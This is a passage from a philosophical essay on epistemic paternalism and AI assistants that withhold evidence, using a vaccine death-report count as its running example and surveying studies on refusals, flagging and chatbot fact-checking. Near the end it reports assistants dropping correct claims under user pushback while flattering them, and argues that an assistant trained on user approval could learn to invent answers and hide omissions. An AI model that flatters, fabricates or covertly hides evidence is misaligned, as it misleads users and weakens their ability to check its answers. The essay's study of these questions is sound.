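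Croce develops this idea into a direct answer to Bullock. He understands autonomy partly as the ability, which people have to different degrees, to make rational choices, and argues that interference is justified if it increases this ability. In one example, Sarah grew up in a village where everyone believes the CIA was behind 9/11 and the Kennedy assassination. She has asked her friend Mary never to discuss the subject. Mary invites her to dinner anyway and shows her counterevidence, along with articles on how closed communities sustain such beliefs. Croce thinks Mary is justified even if Sarah becomes miserable, because Sarah can now choose for herself how to live. The sleeping physics student gains no such ability, so the lectures remain unjustified.

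But Mary adds to Sarah's evidence and hides nothing from her. The story supports an assistant that volunteers counterevidence to a user who would rather not hear it, but not one that removes the conspiracy theorists' arguments. Even Kate's edited CVs may not pass Croce's test. They keep Jerry's bias from affecting one round of hiring, but he will be just as biased the next time he sees a full CV.

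A strict defender of sovereignty would reject the trade altogether. If you invest a friend's savings without asking and return them with a profit, your friend can still complain that the decision wasn't yours to make. The complaint is weaker when the sum is small and you return it quickly, and the algebra tutor's case is similar. The same excuse doesn't apply to an assistant that permanently leaves out the vaccine count.

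Bullock sets aside people who aren't competent to direct their own inquiries, such as young children. Croce shows that the boundary of this group is unclear, since Jerry is a capable adult who can't see his own bias. But nearly everyone misreads some statistics, so if a developer counted users as incompetent for a single blind spot like this, personal sovereignty would protect almost nobody.

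## What an interferer must know about the subject and the person

To meet the burden-of-proof condition, an interferer needs to predict that interfering will help. Goldman thought this called for expertise. In a passage that Joshi quotes, he wrote that before accepting any particular act of epistemic paternalism by an agent, "we must have grounds for taking that agent to be an expert". As Croce summarises Goldman's account, experts have or can find true answers to the core questions of their field. A vaccine-safety specialist would qualify, and so might an AI assistant that answers vaccine-safety questions as accurately.

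### Experts who overlook the person

Croce argues that an interferer needs more than expertise in the subject. In one of his examples, Joseph, a young mathematician, is studying a famous problem that Max Dehn solved in 1900. Joseph doesn't know the solution and has decided to work on the problem as if it were still open, to understand it properly. His supervisor, an outstanding mathematician who pays little attention to other people's needs, tells him the solution before he can say a word. She means to help, but she hasn't considered that Joseph could look up the solution whenever he liked, and would understand it better if he tried first.

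The supervisor's mistake is to give information rather than withhold it, so an assistant can make the same mistake by being too helpful. For example, a student might write "I'm trying to prove this myself, is my first step right?" and the assistant might reply with the whole proof.

Croce later reversed the example. This time the professor doesn't tell the student that anyone has solved the problem, because she thinks he will learn more by struggling with it. He may be too inexperienced to judge this for himself. Her decision is reasonable because she knows the student and what he is training for. An assistant that hid Dehn's solution from everyone who asked about the problem would also hide it from a historian writing about Dehn. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* leaves open how much "friction" is best for each person, but the historian clearly shouldn't get the same amount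 as the student.

Croce also thinks expertise isn't necessary. His example is an earlier version of the story about the recruiter who removes personal details from CVs. Emma knows no more about recruitment than her colleague Frank, but she has noticed his bias against women, and Croce thinks that is enough to justify her interfering. The example shows that an interferer needn't know more about the subject than the other person, but she still needs some knowledge of it. Emma has to know that an applicant's sex is irrelevant to the job. Likewise, a developer can't tell whether users misread the vaccine count unless it knows what can be concluded from the count.

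### Croce's virtuous interferer

Croce replaces the expert with a "virtuous paternalist interferer", who is better placed than the other person in some relevant way, even if only because she lacks a bias that he has. She must also be good at working out what he needs and what he can use, and at weighing the benefit to him against any harms. Suppose Emma knows that Frank is suspicious of his colleagues and that the edited CVs will destroy his trust in her. Croce thinks she would be wrong to give them to him, even though she would be doing the same thing for the same purpose.

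The interferer's judgment must also come from competence, not luck. Croce imagines a doctor who tells a reluctant patient that he is healthy, relying on test results that someone has swapped with another patient's. The two results happen to be identical, so the patient hears the truth, but the doctor's belief that telling him would help was unjustified. A developer could be lucky in the same way if it left out a figure on a hunch and users happened to benefit.

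Croce extends the account to groups and institutions, drawing on the philosopher Miranda Fricker. A research team can be thorough because its members commit to thoroughness together and act on that commitment. Four soldiers can keep a vigilant watch, whatever their motives, because each looks in a different direction. An institution has no will of its own, so it can be virtuous only if the people who design its procedures are virtuous and the procedures encourage and reflect their virtue. Croce offers this as a first attempt, and he expects an interference to become harder to justify as it affects more people.

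By this standard, a developer needs more than well-meaning employees. The developer could divide the work as the soldiers do, with doctors checking what the vaccine count proves and psychologists testing how people read it. But none of these employees will meet the user, so their rule has to let the assistant respond to what each user says. A rule that the assistant must always omit the count fails the standard, even if everyone who wrote it cared about users.

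### The murder case

Croce concentrates on what people need, but an interferer also has to consider what they already know. Joshi shows why with an invented case in which Wadsworth has murdered Green. Mustard knows this and wants to convince Peacock, who has information that Mustard lacks.

| Evidence | Mustard | Peacock |
|---|---|---|
| Wadsworth's fingerprints were on the weapon | Knows | Mustard tells her |
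| Green was about to report Wadsworth's insurance fraud | Knows | Mustard tells her |
| Wadsworth has no alibi | Knows | Mustard tells her |
| Scarlett left the mansion on the evening of the murder | Knows | Mustard withholds it |
| Scarlett and Green had a bitter divorce | Knows | Knows |
| Scarlett works in insurance | Doesn't know | Knows |
| Scarlett has gambling debts that she must pay soon | Doesn't know | Knows |

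Mustard thinks Peacock makes too much of the divorce and would suspect Scarlett of the murder if she knew that Scarlett had been at the mansion. He therefore doesn't tell her about the visit, and Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth is the murderer. But if she had known about it, she would have connected it with Scarlett's job and debts and realised that Scarlett was involved in the insurance fraud. Mustard has unintentionally prevented her from forming this true and important belief, which is an epistemic spillover.

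Whether Peacock is worse off overall depends on how the visit would have changed her beliefs. If it would have convinced her that Scarlett was the murderer, Mustard has saved her from a serious mistake. If it would only have made her a little less sure about Wadsworth, she has probably lost more than she gained. Joshi therefore treats the risk of spillovers as a reason against withholding evidence, but one that other reasons can outweigh, as he thinks they do in criminal trials.

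He also gives a moral reason. If Peacock has nothing to tell the police about Scarlett and they convict the innocent Mrs White, Mustard would be partly responsible. Joshi compares Mustard to an artist who pollutes a lake while painting a beautiful mural and can't excuse the pollution by pointing to the mural. The comparison works well for Mrs White, who gained nothing from Mustard's decision. It is less convincing when the same person gets both the benefit and the harm, since doctors rightly prescribe drugs that have side effects. But doctors normally ask the patient first, which a paternalist doesn't do.

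### The containment dilemma

Mustard could have avoided the spillover if he had known more about Peacock. Joshi thinks experts who try to guide the public on policy face a further problem, because the evidence they withhold may matter in fields they know little about.

Suppose a climate scientist wants to persuade a sceptic who fears heavy regulation. The scientist talks about new green jobs and leaves out the economic costs. The sceptic correctly comes to believe that human activity is causing severe climate change, but also comes to believe that preventing it will cost very little. If that second belief is false, the scientist has introduced a new mistake while correcting the first.

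An expert who considers only her own field won't foresee such effects. To predict them, she has to make judgments about economics, where she isn't an expert. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this "epistemic trespassing". Joshi's example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and then claimed, without good evidence, that large doses of vitamin C could cure cancer.

Someone with expertise in many fields could escape the dilemma, but Joshi doubts that such people exist. He cites Philip Tetlock's studies, in which experts on geopolitics predicted events no better than lay people. The better forecasters tended to be less certain of their views. If so, the people most confident that they should interfere may be among the least qualified to do it.

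A panel of specialists seems more promising, because a climate scientist and an economist can each stay within their own field, but the panel would still have to work out which fields the withheld evidence affects. It would also know no more than Mustard did about what each member of the public already believes.

### What an assistant knows about its users

An assistant can draw on medicine, economics and law in a single answer, so it could perhaps do some of the panel's work. Before deciding to withhold the vaccine count, a developer could ask the assistant to list every question the count might help answer, then have specialists check the list. Tetlock studied people, so his results don't show that an assistant would do this badly, but they are a reason to test it. A good list would mostly discourage the developer from withholding the count, since each item would be a question some user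 might be asking.

An interferer should also know how well the system for reporting deaths after vaccination works. Suppose the authorities have received 400 reports of deaths in the week after the injection, when about 1,900 deaths would be expected anyway. If the vaccine causes few or no deaths, about four-fifths of the deaths went unreported. The system isn't meant to record every death, but someone who knows how many go unreported can see that a low count is weak evidence of safety, and that a sudden rise might only mean that more people have started sending in reports. A user who never sees the count can't work this out.

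Suppose the user is a nurse who knows that two of her patients died within a week of the injection and that nobody reported either death. She may have assumed this was unusual. The count would show her that it is common, and she might start filing reports, which could help the authorities notice a real side effect. The developer could have foreseen that the count matters to people who study reporting systems, but it couldn't have known about her two patients. Like Mustard, it may understand the subject well and still not know what the other person would do with the evidence.

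An assistant learns some of this information from conversation. The nurse may mention her job, or an assistant with a memory may recall it from last month. But users often have no reason to mention what matters. Peacock wouldn't tell Mustard about Scarlett's debts, because they seem to have nothing to do with the murder until she learns that Scarlett was at the mansion, which is the fact Mustard is withholding. He could ask about Scarlett's finances, but the question would suggest that Scarlett was involved.

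Users may also think they have nothing to add. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns that because AI systems are so often right, users may assume the system has already taken their reasons into account. If the assistant leaves the count out of its answer, the nurse might then assume that the answer takes into account everything she knows, including the two deaths she never mentioned.

A developer that sets a rule in training has even less information, because it has to guess what future users will know and believe. People often make such guesses badly. Joshi cites research showing that Americans tend to think their political opponents hold more extreme views than they really do. People who are more politically active, and try harder to persuade others, are more likely to make this mistake. A rule can allow for some differences between users, for instance by telling the assistant to give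 the count to anyone who says they work in health care, but it would still fail a nurse who doesn't mention her job.

The evidence can change after training too. In *The Censor's Burden*, Joshi argues that blocking future evidence against a claim takes more justification than believing the claim. For example, a researcher who finds an effect in one large study can reasonably believe that it is real, but she shouldn't ignore later studies that fail to find it. A developer might have good evidence that a vaccine is safe when it adopts a rule to leave out a count of 400 deaths. If a contaminated batch later pushes the count to 5,000, the rule will hide a warning sign. The developer could reduce this risk by making the rule lapse when the count passes the expected number of deaths.

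### Whether spillovers are usually harmful

Withholding evidence can also have good side effects. A user who never sees the vaccine count won't misread it, and so won't conclude that health officials are covering up deaths. Joshi accepts this, but expects the side effects to be bad on the whole because people are generally good at recognising what evidence shows. They can tell from wet streets that it has rained, and from a 20-point lead in the polls that a candidate will probably win. He compares our biases to optical illusions, which don't show that our eyesight is usually unreliable.

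Good's theorem supports the claim for ideal reasoners, because it applies to every decision they face, including ones the paternalist hasn't thought of. The claim is harder to support for ordinary people. Most of us have often seen what makes streets wet, but few have had that much practice with medical statistics. In one of the drug facts box trials, most participants who hadn't seen the boxes greatly overestimated a drug's benefit. A developer is also likely to withhold the facts that people interpret worst, so people's general reliability is weak evidence of how well they would interpret those facts.

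How much people misread evidence depends partly on why they reject expert opinion. Some writers claim that people reject it to fit in with their friends, so giving them reasons is useless and communicators should use advertising methods instead. Davies disputes this on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, and suggests elsewhere that people disagree with experts because they start from different background beliefs. If so, they may be responding sensibly to the evidence they have. That would support Joshi's view of people's abilities and make it more important to know their background beliefs.

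Joshi can also reply that someone may misread a fact's bearing on one question but not on another. Peacock gives the divorce too much weight but can still work out that Scarlett was involved in the fraud. This is plausible when the second conclusion doesn't depend on the mistake. Someone could wrongly find the vaccine count alarming and still learn from it that most deaths go unreported. But the belief in a cover-up follows from the misreading, so withholding the count would prevent both errors.

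The spillovers from leaving out the count could therefore be positive even if most users would read it correctly. Suppose that everyone who misreads the count forms two further false beliefs, that officials are hiding deaths and that other vaccines are deadly too. Everyone who reads it correctly gains one further true belief, about how the reporting system works. If 300 out of 1,000 users would misread the count, leaving it out prevents 600 further false beliefs and 700 further true ones. If 400 would misread it, leaving it out prevents 800 false beliefs and 600 true ones. If all these beliefs matter equally, the spillovers are harmful overall in the first case and beneficial in the second.

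These numbers are invented, and they compare only two options, leaving out the count and giving it without explanation. But they show that general confidence in people's reasoning is not enough to support Joshi's claim. A developer could find out more by asking test users whether they think the vaccine is safe and also what they have come to believe about health officials, other vaccines and the reporting system.

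## Whether a reliable adviser needs to filter at all

Suppose an assistant meets these demands. It knows what the vaccine count proves, how users tend to misread it, and roughly what else they might learn from it. Instead of leaving the count out, such an assistant could give it and say how much it is worth. This suggests an argument that reliability can't justify filtering:

1. The assistant judges better than the user how much a piece of evidence proves.
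2. If the user recognises this, they will accept the assistant's account of what the evidence is worth, so seeing the evidence won't mislead them.
3. If the user doesn't recognise this, they have no reason to accept the assistant's decision about what they may see.
4. So the assistant's reliability removes the need for filtering where users recognise it, and doesn't license filtering where they don't.

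Philosophers dispute how people should respond to a better-informed adviser, and whether trusting users will accept the assistant's account depends on the answer. The claim about distrustful users has a different difficulty, which is that a paternalist interferes without asking and may think the interference is justified even if the person has no reason to accept it.

### Preemption

A speaker preempts evidence by telling people in advance that it exists and that the speaker has already taken it into account. An assistant might say, "You will see a figure of 400 reported deaths. I have allowed for it, and the vaccine is still very safe." Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, argues that if you are justified in believing what someone tells you, you are generally also justified in assuming they considered a large and representative sample of the evidence. So a user can't sensibly accept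 on the assistant's word that the vaccine is safe while supposing that the assistant overlooked the count.

Begby also argues from probability theory. Evidence tends to change our beliefs more when we didn't expect it. Seeing 400 reported deaths may alarm someone who had no warning, but someone who already expected that figure learns almost nothing from it.

Unreliable speakers can use preemption too. Begby gives the example of the television host Bill O'Reilly, who told viewers in 2015 that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he inherited, and then gave his own explanation. In a book chapter also called *Evidential Preemption*, Begby warns of "epistemic inoculation", which stops people from using contrary evidence to correct their beliefs.

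In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) denies that a warning about contrary opinions itself gives you a reason to discount them. Suppose you ask a stranger the time, and she says it is 2 pm but that other people may tell you it is 4 pm. You should trust her less than if she had only said 2 pm. Such a warning is more persuasive from a law professor who tells you that a court decision is wrong but that others will defend it. You can reasonably ignore most of the people who later defend it in a bar, but you could have done so without the warning, because you already knew that she was the expert. If an equally eminent professor disagrees with her, her warning gives you no reason to ignore him.

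Butzer agrees that the predicted evidence shouldn't affect you much when it arrives, but only because you should have taken it into account when you heard the warning. The existence of 400 reports is evidence about the vaccine whether you learn of it from an assistant or a website. The philosopher Thomas Kelly objected to preemption with a case where two equally good experts would each warn you about the other, and a coin toss decides which one you meet first. Your final belief shouldn't depend on the coin toss. Begby accepted this, but replied that a warning can still work if you have good reason to trust one speaker and know nothing about the other. Butzer thinks that even then, hearing that a seemingly credible person disagrees should make you slightly less confident.

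A user who trusts an assistant and later finds the count on an unfamiliar website is in the position Begby describes. Begby and Butzer disagree about what the warning adds, but both think the right response depends on how much reason the user has to trust the assistant. That supports the second premise and also shows that an assistant should do more than warn. If the assistant adds that about 1,900 people in the vaccinated group would have died that week anyway, the user gets new evidence about what the count means, and Butzer's objection doesn't apply to that evidence.

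### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers also use "preemption" for a different idea, called the replacement view here. Linda Zagzebski holds that when you learn what an authority believes, that fact should replace your own reasons on the question. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that she took the idea from Joseph Raz's work on authority.

The main argument for replacement appeals to the authority's track record. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while you get 70% right on your own, and your mistakes are unrelated to its. You will disagree on 32% of questions, and the assistant will be right in 89% of those disagreements. If you follow it every time, you will be right 95% of the time. If you go with your own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, you will be right only 82.5% of the time.

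But people needn't choose at random. Dormandy argues that someone who adds an authority's word to their own reasons in the right way can do at least as well as someone who replaces those reasons with it. For example, a nurse who usually follows the assistant, but trusts her own judgment when she knows of unreported deaths, might do better than 95%. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Christoph Jäger points out that replacement gives especially odd results when you and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. A user who had worked out why the count doesn't show causation would have to stop relying on that reasoning and believe the conclusion because the assistant said so.

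Neither view gives an assistant much reason to filter what a trusting user sees. If users replace their own reasons with the assistant's verdict, seeing the count won't change what they believe. If they add the verdict to their own reasons, they may still give the count too much weight, but they also need the count to work out whether they know something the assistant missed.

### Lange's account of deference to AI

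Benjamin Lange applies this debate to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He thinks some systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities", which are much better placed than their users to answer questions in some field. Lange rejects the replacement view even for these systems, which don't get tired and may be more accurate than any human expert, because he thinks the usual objections apply more strongly to AI. Users may come to see an accurate system as infallible. It may also influence what else they read, making its mistakes harder to notice. And a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing what it was based on gives up her own reasons and has no others to replace them.

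Lange concludes that a system's output should count as one strong reason among others. Users should defer to a reliable system by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four situations:

- The question falls outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
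- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange writes about users deciding whether to defer, not developers deciding what to show them. But a hidden filter would make his advice hard to follow. Users can't know that a reliable source disagrees if the assistant has removed it, or judge what the system failed to consider without knowing what it did consider. A filter that hides the assistant's own past errors would be even worse.

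Lange's objection about missing reasons is weaker for an assistant that can explain its answers in conversation, although the explanation may not reflect how it reached them. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard. Medical imaging systems come close when they have a narrow task, thorough clinical testing and doctors who can question odd results. A general assistant answers questions in so many fields that its accuracy in one is limited evidence of its accuracy in the others.

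### How much trust informing requires

So far the argument has treated recognition as all or nothing, but people can trust an adviser partly. In the burglary trial, the earlier conviction should have raised the jurors' estimate of guilt from 20% to 33%, but it raised their estimate to 71%. Suppose a reliable adviser tells them that the correct figure is 33%, and they move a share *t* of the way towards it. Their estimate is then 38 × (1 − *t*) points too high. Withholding the conviction would have left it 13 points too low, so informing them produces a smaller error when *t* is more than about 0.66.

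| What the jurors hear | Final estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the conviction | 20% | 13 |
| The conviction alone | 71% | 38 |
| The conviction and the adviser's figure, *t* = 0.5 | 52% | 19 |
| The conviction and the adviser's figure, *t* = 0.8 | 41% | 8 |

Jurors who move halfway to the adviser's figure do better than if they had heard about the conviction without advice, but worse than if they had never heard about it. When the other evidence is strong, they can move much less and still do better than if the conviction had been withheld. If the probability of guilt on that evidence is already 80%, withholding the conviction and admitting it without advice cause nearly equal errors, so almost any movement towards the adviser's figure makes informing jurors better than withholding.

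A defender of filtering can also propose that the adviser withhold the conviction but still say guilt is 33% likely. Jurors who move halfway from 20% to that figure end up at 27%, an error of only 7 points. The assistant that omits the vaccine count and says the vaccine is very safe does much the same. If *t* is the same either way and less than 1, withholding the evidence in this way always leaves people closer to the truth than disclosing it, because they start closer. The second premise therefore holds fully only for users who accept everything the assistant says about the evidence.

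However, people may well move further when they hear a reason. A juror who learns that 30% of innocent defendants have a similar conviction can see why the conviction proves so little, while one who hears only "33%" has to take that figure on trust. If the explanation moves people 80% of the way, the unexplained figure works better only if it moves them more than 43% of the way.

Filtering also works only if people don't find the evidence elsewhere. Jurors aren't supposed to investigate the case themselves, but an assistant's users can search freely. Suppose the same numbers applied to users, and that those who found the evidence elsewhere jumped to 71%. Even if an explanation moved people only halfway, informing them would beat withholding the evidence once more than about 23% of them found it elsewhere.

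### Replies in favour of filtering

Some people can't disregard what they have seen, even when they accept that it proves little. That is a good reason to withhold evidence that deserves no weight, such as students' names on exam scripts. It is a weaker reason to withhold the vaccine count, because users don't have to forget the count, only to compare it with the expected number of deaths. An assistant can also check whether they have done so, for example by asking what count would worry them. The reply survives a long explanation only where the evidence affects people in a way that understanding doesn't change, as with jurors who dislike burglars. (Experiments have measured how much explanations help.)

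Distrust is harder to deal with, because users may distrust an assistant that deserves their trust. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* argues that people in an echo chamber, a community that teaches its members to distrust outsiders, can follow good epistemic practices and still be led further astray. Moore (2018) agrees with the philosopher Stephen John that climate sceptics typically accept scientific standards but doubt that scientific institutions are working as they should. Such people might have more accurate beliefs if an assistant quietly removed misleading evidence, whether or not they had reason to accept the filtering. The third premise is compatible with this, since it shows only that the developer couldn't justify the filter to them by appealing to the assistant's reliability, which they had no reason to believe in.

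An explanation can still help these users because they can check some of it. Someone who suspects the developer of working for vaccine companies can look up the ordinary death rate and work out the 1,900 expected deaths. The reply still applies to people who also reject the official death rate, but they are the least likely to keep using an assistant whose answers they suspect.

People also have limited time and attention. *Epistemic Paternalism in Public Health* quotes the sociologist Bill Durodié's worry that a right to know about risks would leave consumers "permanently bombarded with reams of information". Even experts can have too much information. The Incidental Economist's *Two cheers for medical paternalism* describes a doctor, Ingelfinger, who developed a cancer he had studied for much of his career. Conflicting expert opinions left him and his family, several of them also doctors,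 increasingly confused. A friend told him he needed a doctor, and he was greatly relieved when he let someone else take charge.

But Ingelfinger chose to hand over the decision, so his case supports deciding for people who ask for that. Limited attention is also a better reason to shorten an answer than to omit it. An assistant can put the conclusion first and let users ask for the rest. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* recommends similar interfaces, which let people "drill down" into the evidence behind a claim. Limited attention therefore doesn't justify withholding the count from someone who asked for it.

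Other users trust assistants too much to check anything. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, though the researchers usually couldn't tell whether this had happened. Some users treated the assistant as an authority over their lives, asked its permission for basic decisions and said it knew better than they did. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average.

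Users' excessive trust in an assistant is a poor reason for it to filter evidence. If the assistant is right, users who believe everything it says will also believe its explanation of the count. If it is wrong, it may filter out the evidence that would have made them doubt it. *Position* warns that users may treat an assistant as an "oracle", and hiding the evidence behind its answers would make that habit harder to break.

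All this assumes the assistant keeps giving a correct explanation when a user argues with it. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested 14 models with scripted challenges such as "That's completely false." The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, though they apologised to, praised or otherwise validated the user in 85%. They dropped the claim without replacing it in 15% of replies, with rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. In 57% of replies about health advice, they deferred to someone else, often by recommending a doctor.

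The study doesn't assess which responses were appropriate, and a referral can be good advice. But if an assistant abandons its explanation of the vaccine count as soon as a user objects, the user may become more convinced of their mistake. Informing such users would then work less well than the calculation suggests, even if they trusted the assistant at first. A developer could filter the count, but it would have good reason to try training the assistant to stand by its explanations first, since users will dispute its answers on other subjects too.

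### Secrecy

An assistant weakens a filter by disclosing it. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) describes rules that exclude evidence as "blindfolding" jurors, who usually can't get around the rules even if they know about them. But a user who is told "I have left out a figure that people often misread" can search for the figure or ask another assistant. The user may also assume that the figure is worse than it is, and so end up with a more alarming belief than if the assistant had given the figure and explained it.

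Keeping the filter secret avoids this only until somebody discovers it. Users can compare assistants, a journalist can test one with hundreds of questions, and an employee can leak its instructions. Moore cites "climategate", in which private emails between prominent climate scientists became public on the eve of an international summit in 2009. Many passages looked underhanded to people who didn't know the field. A leaked instruction to hide reports of deaths after vaccination would look at least as bad, and in this case the public would be right that someone had hidden something.

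The damage would extend beyond vaccines. Suppose that after discovering the filter, users moved only 0.5 of the way towards the assistant's view, down from 0.8. In the burglary example, that would increase the error after an explanation from 8 points to 19, making it worse to inform users than to withhold the information. The developer might then conclude that it had to filter more because users no longer believed its explanations, even though its own secret filtering had caused their distrust.

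Developers could reduce this risk by publishing a general list of what their assistants filter, as courts publish rules of evidence. But most users won't read it, and those who do will know where to look for what is missing. A filter that users know about and can easily get around may still help them avoid distractions, but it can't reliably keep a fact from someone who wants to know it.

### Aird's puzzle

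Aird reaches a similar impasse. He grants that epistemic paternalism is sometimes justified, but doubts that governments and large companies can be relied on to filter for the public's benefit. Since nobody else has the power to filter on a large scale, he concludes that nobody can use epistemic paternalism against Covid misinformation, which will therefore keep spreading.

Aird compares filtering with a police state that prevents murder by watching everyone all the time. Such a state would be wrong even if its leaders had good intentions, because it would violate people's rights. He sees no similar objection to filtering if we could be sure that institutions would use it only for good. But a government that gains the power to remove misinformation could later use it to silence journalists who report its corruption. Goldman also thought history gave us reason to be very cautious about state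 control of information.

Aird suspects that the puzzle may be unavoidable. If untrustworthy institutions encourage conspiracy theories, then people most need protection from these theories where institutions are least fit to provide it. Where institutions are trustworthy, there will probably be fewer such theories, so filtering probably won't be needed. This resembles the argument about reliable assistants, but it concerns whether institutions deserve trust, not whether people recognise that they do. A hostile campaign may cause widespread distrust of a trustworthy health authority, and Aird's reasoning doesn't show that filtering would be either unsafe or unnecessary in that case.

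Aird's conclusion that nobody can effectively combat misinformation is too strong. It would follow only if filtering were the only effective method, and he acknowledges in a note that there are others, such as independent fact-checking. Another is explaining misleading evidence to the people who ask about it. One of his examples is the claim that reports to the American vaccine database VAERS show that Covid vaccines are dangerous. The reports are public, and anyone can submit one. Aird defines misinformation as information intended to mislead, even if it is true, and he counts this use of the reports as misinformation. By that definition, an assistant that gives the number of reports to someone who asks and explains what it proves isn't spreading misinformation. A company that the public can't trust to filter might also explain the number badly, but users who have both the number and the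 explanation can ask somebody else to check them.

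## Experiments on filtering, flagging and informing

In the burglary example, the choice between explaining the evidence and withholding it depended on invented numbers for how much an explanation changes people's minds and how many of them find the evidence elsewhere. Researchers have measured some real values, though mostly for news headlines and conspiracy theories rather than medical statistics.

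### What a good test would measure

An experiment that measures only belief in false claims can make a useless intervention look successful. Suppose people believe 60% of the true headlines they see and 30% of the false ones, and a warning to doubt everything lowers these figures to 40% and 10%. They now believe fewer false headlines but are no better at telling them from true ones. Many researchers therefore measure discernment, the percentage of true headlines people believe minus the percentage of false ones. In this example, discernment is 30 points before and after the warning.

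Discernment is measured only on the claims in the test, so it misses epistemic spillovers. A good test would also include related questions and be repeated weeks later to check whether the effect had faded.

The result also depends on the comparison group. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect depends on what people would have done without it. In a study he describes, people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs about crime rates and vaccine safety than people who looked nothing up, but did no better than people who searched the internet themselves. Likewise, a filter might look helpful if users would otherwise have read rumours, but harmful if they would have read a good encyclopedia article.

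### Removing reshared posts from Facebook

*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months during the 2020 US election. The users had consented to take part, so this wasn't epistemic paternalism, but it shows what effects a filter can have outside a laboratory.

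Guess and colleagues found that these users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. The users clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked on partisan news less often. Guess and colleagues detected no effect on the users' beliefs or opinions. The users' knowledge of the news fell, but it is uncertain whether this would be true of all Facebook users.

A veritist should worry most about the loss of knowledge. The filter selected posts by how they had reached the feed rather than by whether they were true, so it removed ordinary news along with the untrustworthy material. A filter aimed only at false claims might avoid this loss, but a rule against giving the vaccine count wouldn't, because the count is accurate.

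The lack of change in opinions is harder to interpret. Princeton SPIA (2023) quotes Guess as finding "limited evidence" that such platform features affect political attitudes off the platform. But people can keep the same opinion of a candidate while learning or forgetting a lot about the election. Participants could also get news from television and other websites, so the experiment can't show what would happen if every source used the same filter.

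### What users do after a refusal

An assistant that refuses to answer is filtering openly. Researchers have studied how much users dislike such refusals, but this dislike doesn't show how refusals affect users' beliefs.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people evaluate an AI system over 18 questions. For some participants the system never refused, while for others it refused rarely or often, with or without giving a reason. Participants liked correct answers best, but they preferred made-up answers to refusals even though they rated the made-up answers less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason made refusals more satisfying only when they were rare. Participants also didn't think a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer.

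*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of refusal in a study of 480 people. Partial answers, which were deliberately vague or incomplete and did not say that the assistant was refusing anything, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. These answers are more like the reply that leaves out the vaccine count than like the GPT-5 answer that listed what it was withholding.

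Users' approval is therefore a poor guide to which kind of withholding is justified. An assistant trained only to satisfy users could learn to invent answers instead of refusing, and to hide what it leaves out.

Neither study measured what participants believed afterwards or whether they looked elsewhere. Kireyev's data on refusals show only whether users sent another message. To judge whether a refusal protects users' beliefs, a developer would need to know how many take the same question to a search engine or another assistant.

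### Flagging headlines

Flagging leaves information available but marks it as false, doubtful or disputed. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, summarise earlier research on warning labels. Labels from fact-checkers usually make people less likely to believe or share false claims, and they influence even people who distrust fact-checkers. But the effects are sometimes modest, and the labels may not fully correct a false belief in the long run.

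Labels can also have side effects. When fact-checkers label only some false posts, readers may assume that the unlabelled ones are true. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, though not every experiment has found it. A mistaken label can also reduce trust in accurate content. An assistant could cause both problems. For example, if it usually warns about doubtful figures, users may assume that a figure without a warning has been verified.

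In an early experiment on AI fact-checks, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. They asked some participants which headlines they believed and others which they would share. Fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5 made no significant difference to discernment, while fact-checks written by people raised it by 18 percentage points, mainly because participants believed more of the true headlines.

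ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13. Belief in true headlines fell by 13 percentage points when ChatGPT called them false. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them, perhaps because readers took its uncertainty to mean that the story might well be true. Its correct verdicts did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's beliefs, though willingness to share the true headlines it confirmed rose by 11 points.

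ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old. In two experiments with 705 participants in total, He and colleagues used GPT-5.1 with web search. They gave the chatbot a left-wing or right-wing persona and restricted its sources to match, to test whether people would accept corrections from the other side. People mostly did. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after discussing it with the chatbot. The table shows the average change in each experiment.

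| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. On the first experiment's figures, the chatbot's definite verdicts on true headlines raise average trust in them only if slightly more than half are correct. ChatGPT 3.5 fell short, with three of seven correct. GPT-5.1 easily exceeded that threshold, labelling 80% to 91% of true headlines correctly, depending on the persona and the experiment. Accuracy may therefore explain much of the difference between the two studies.

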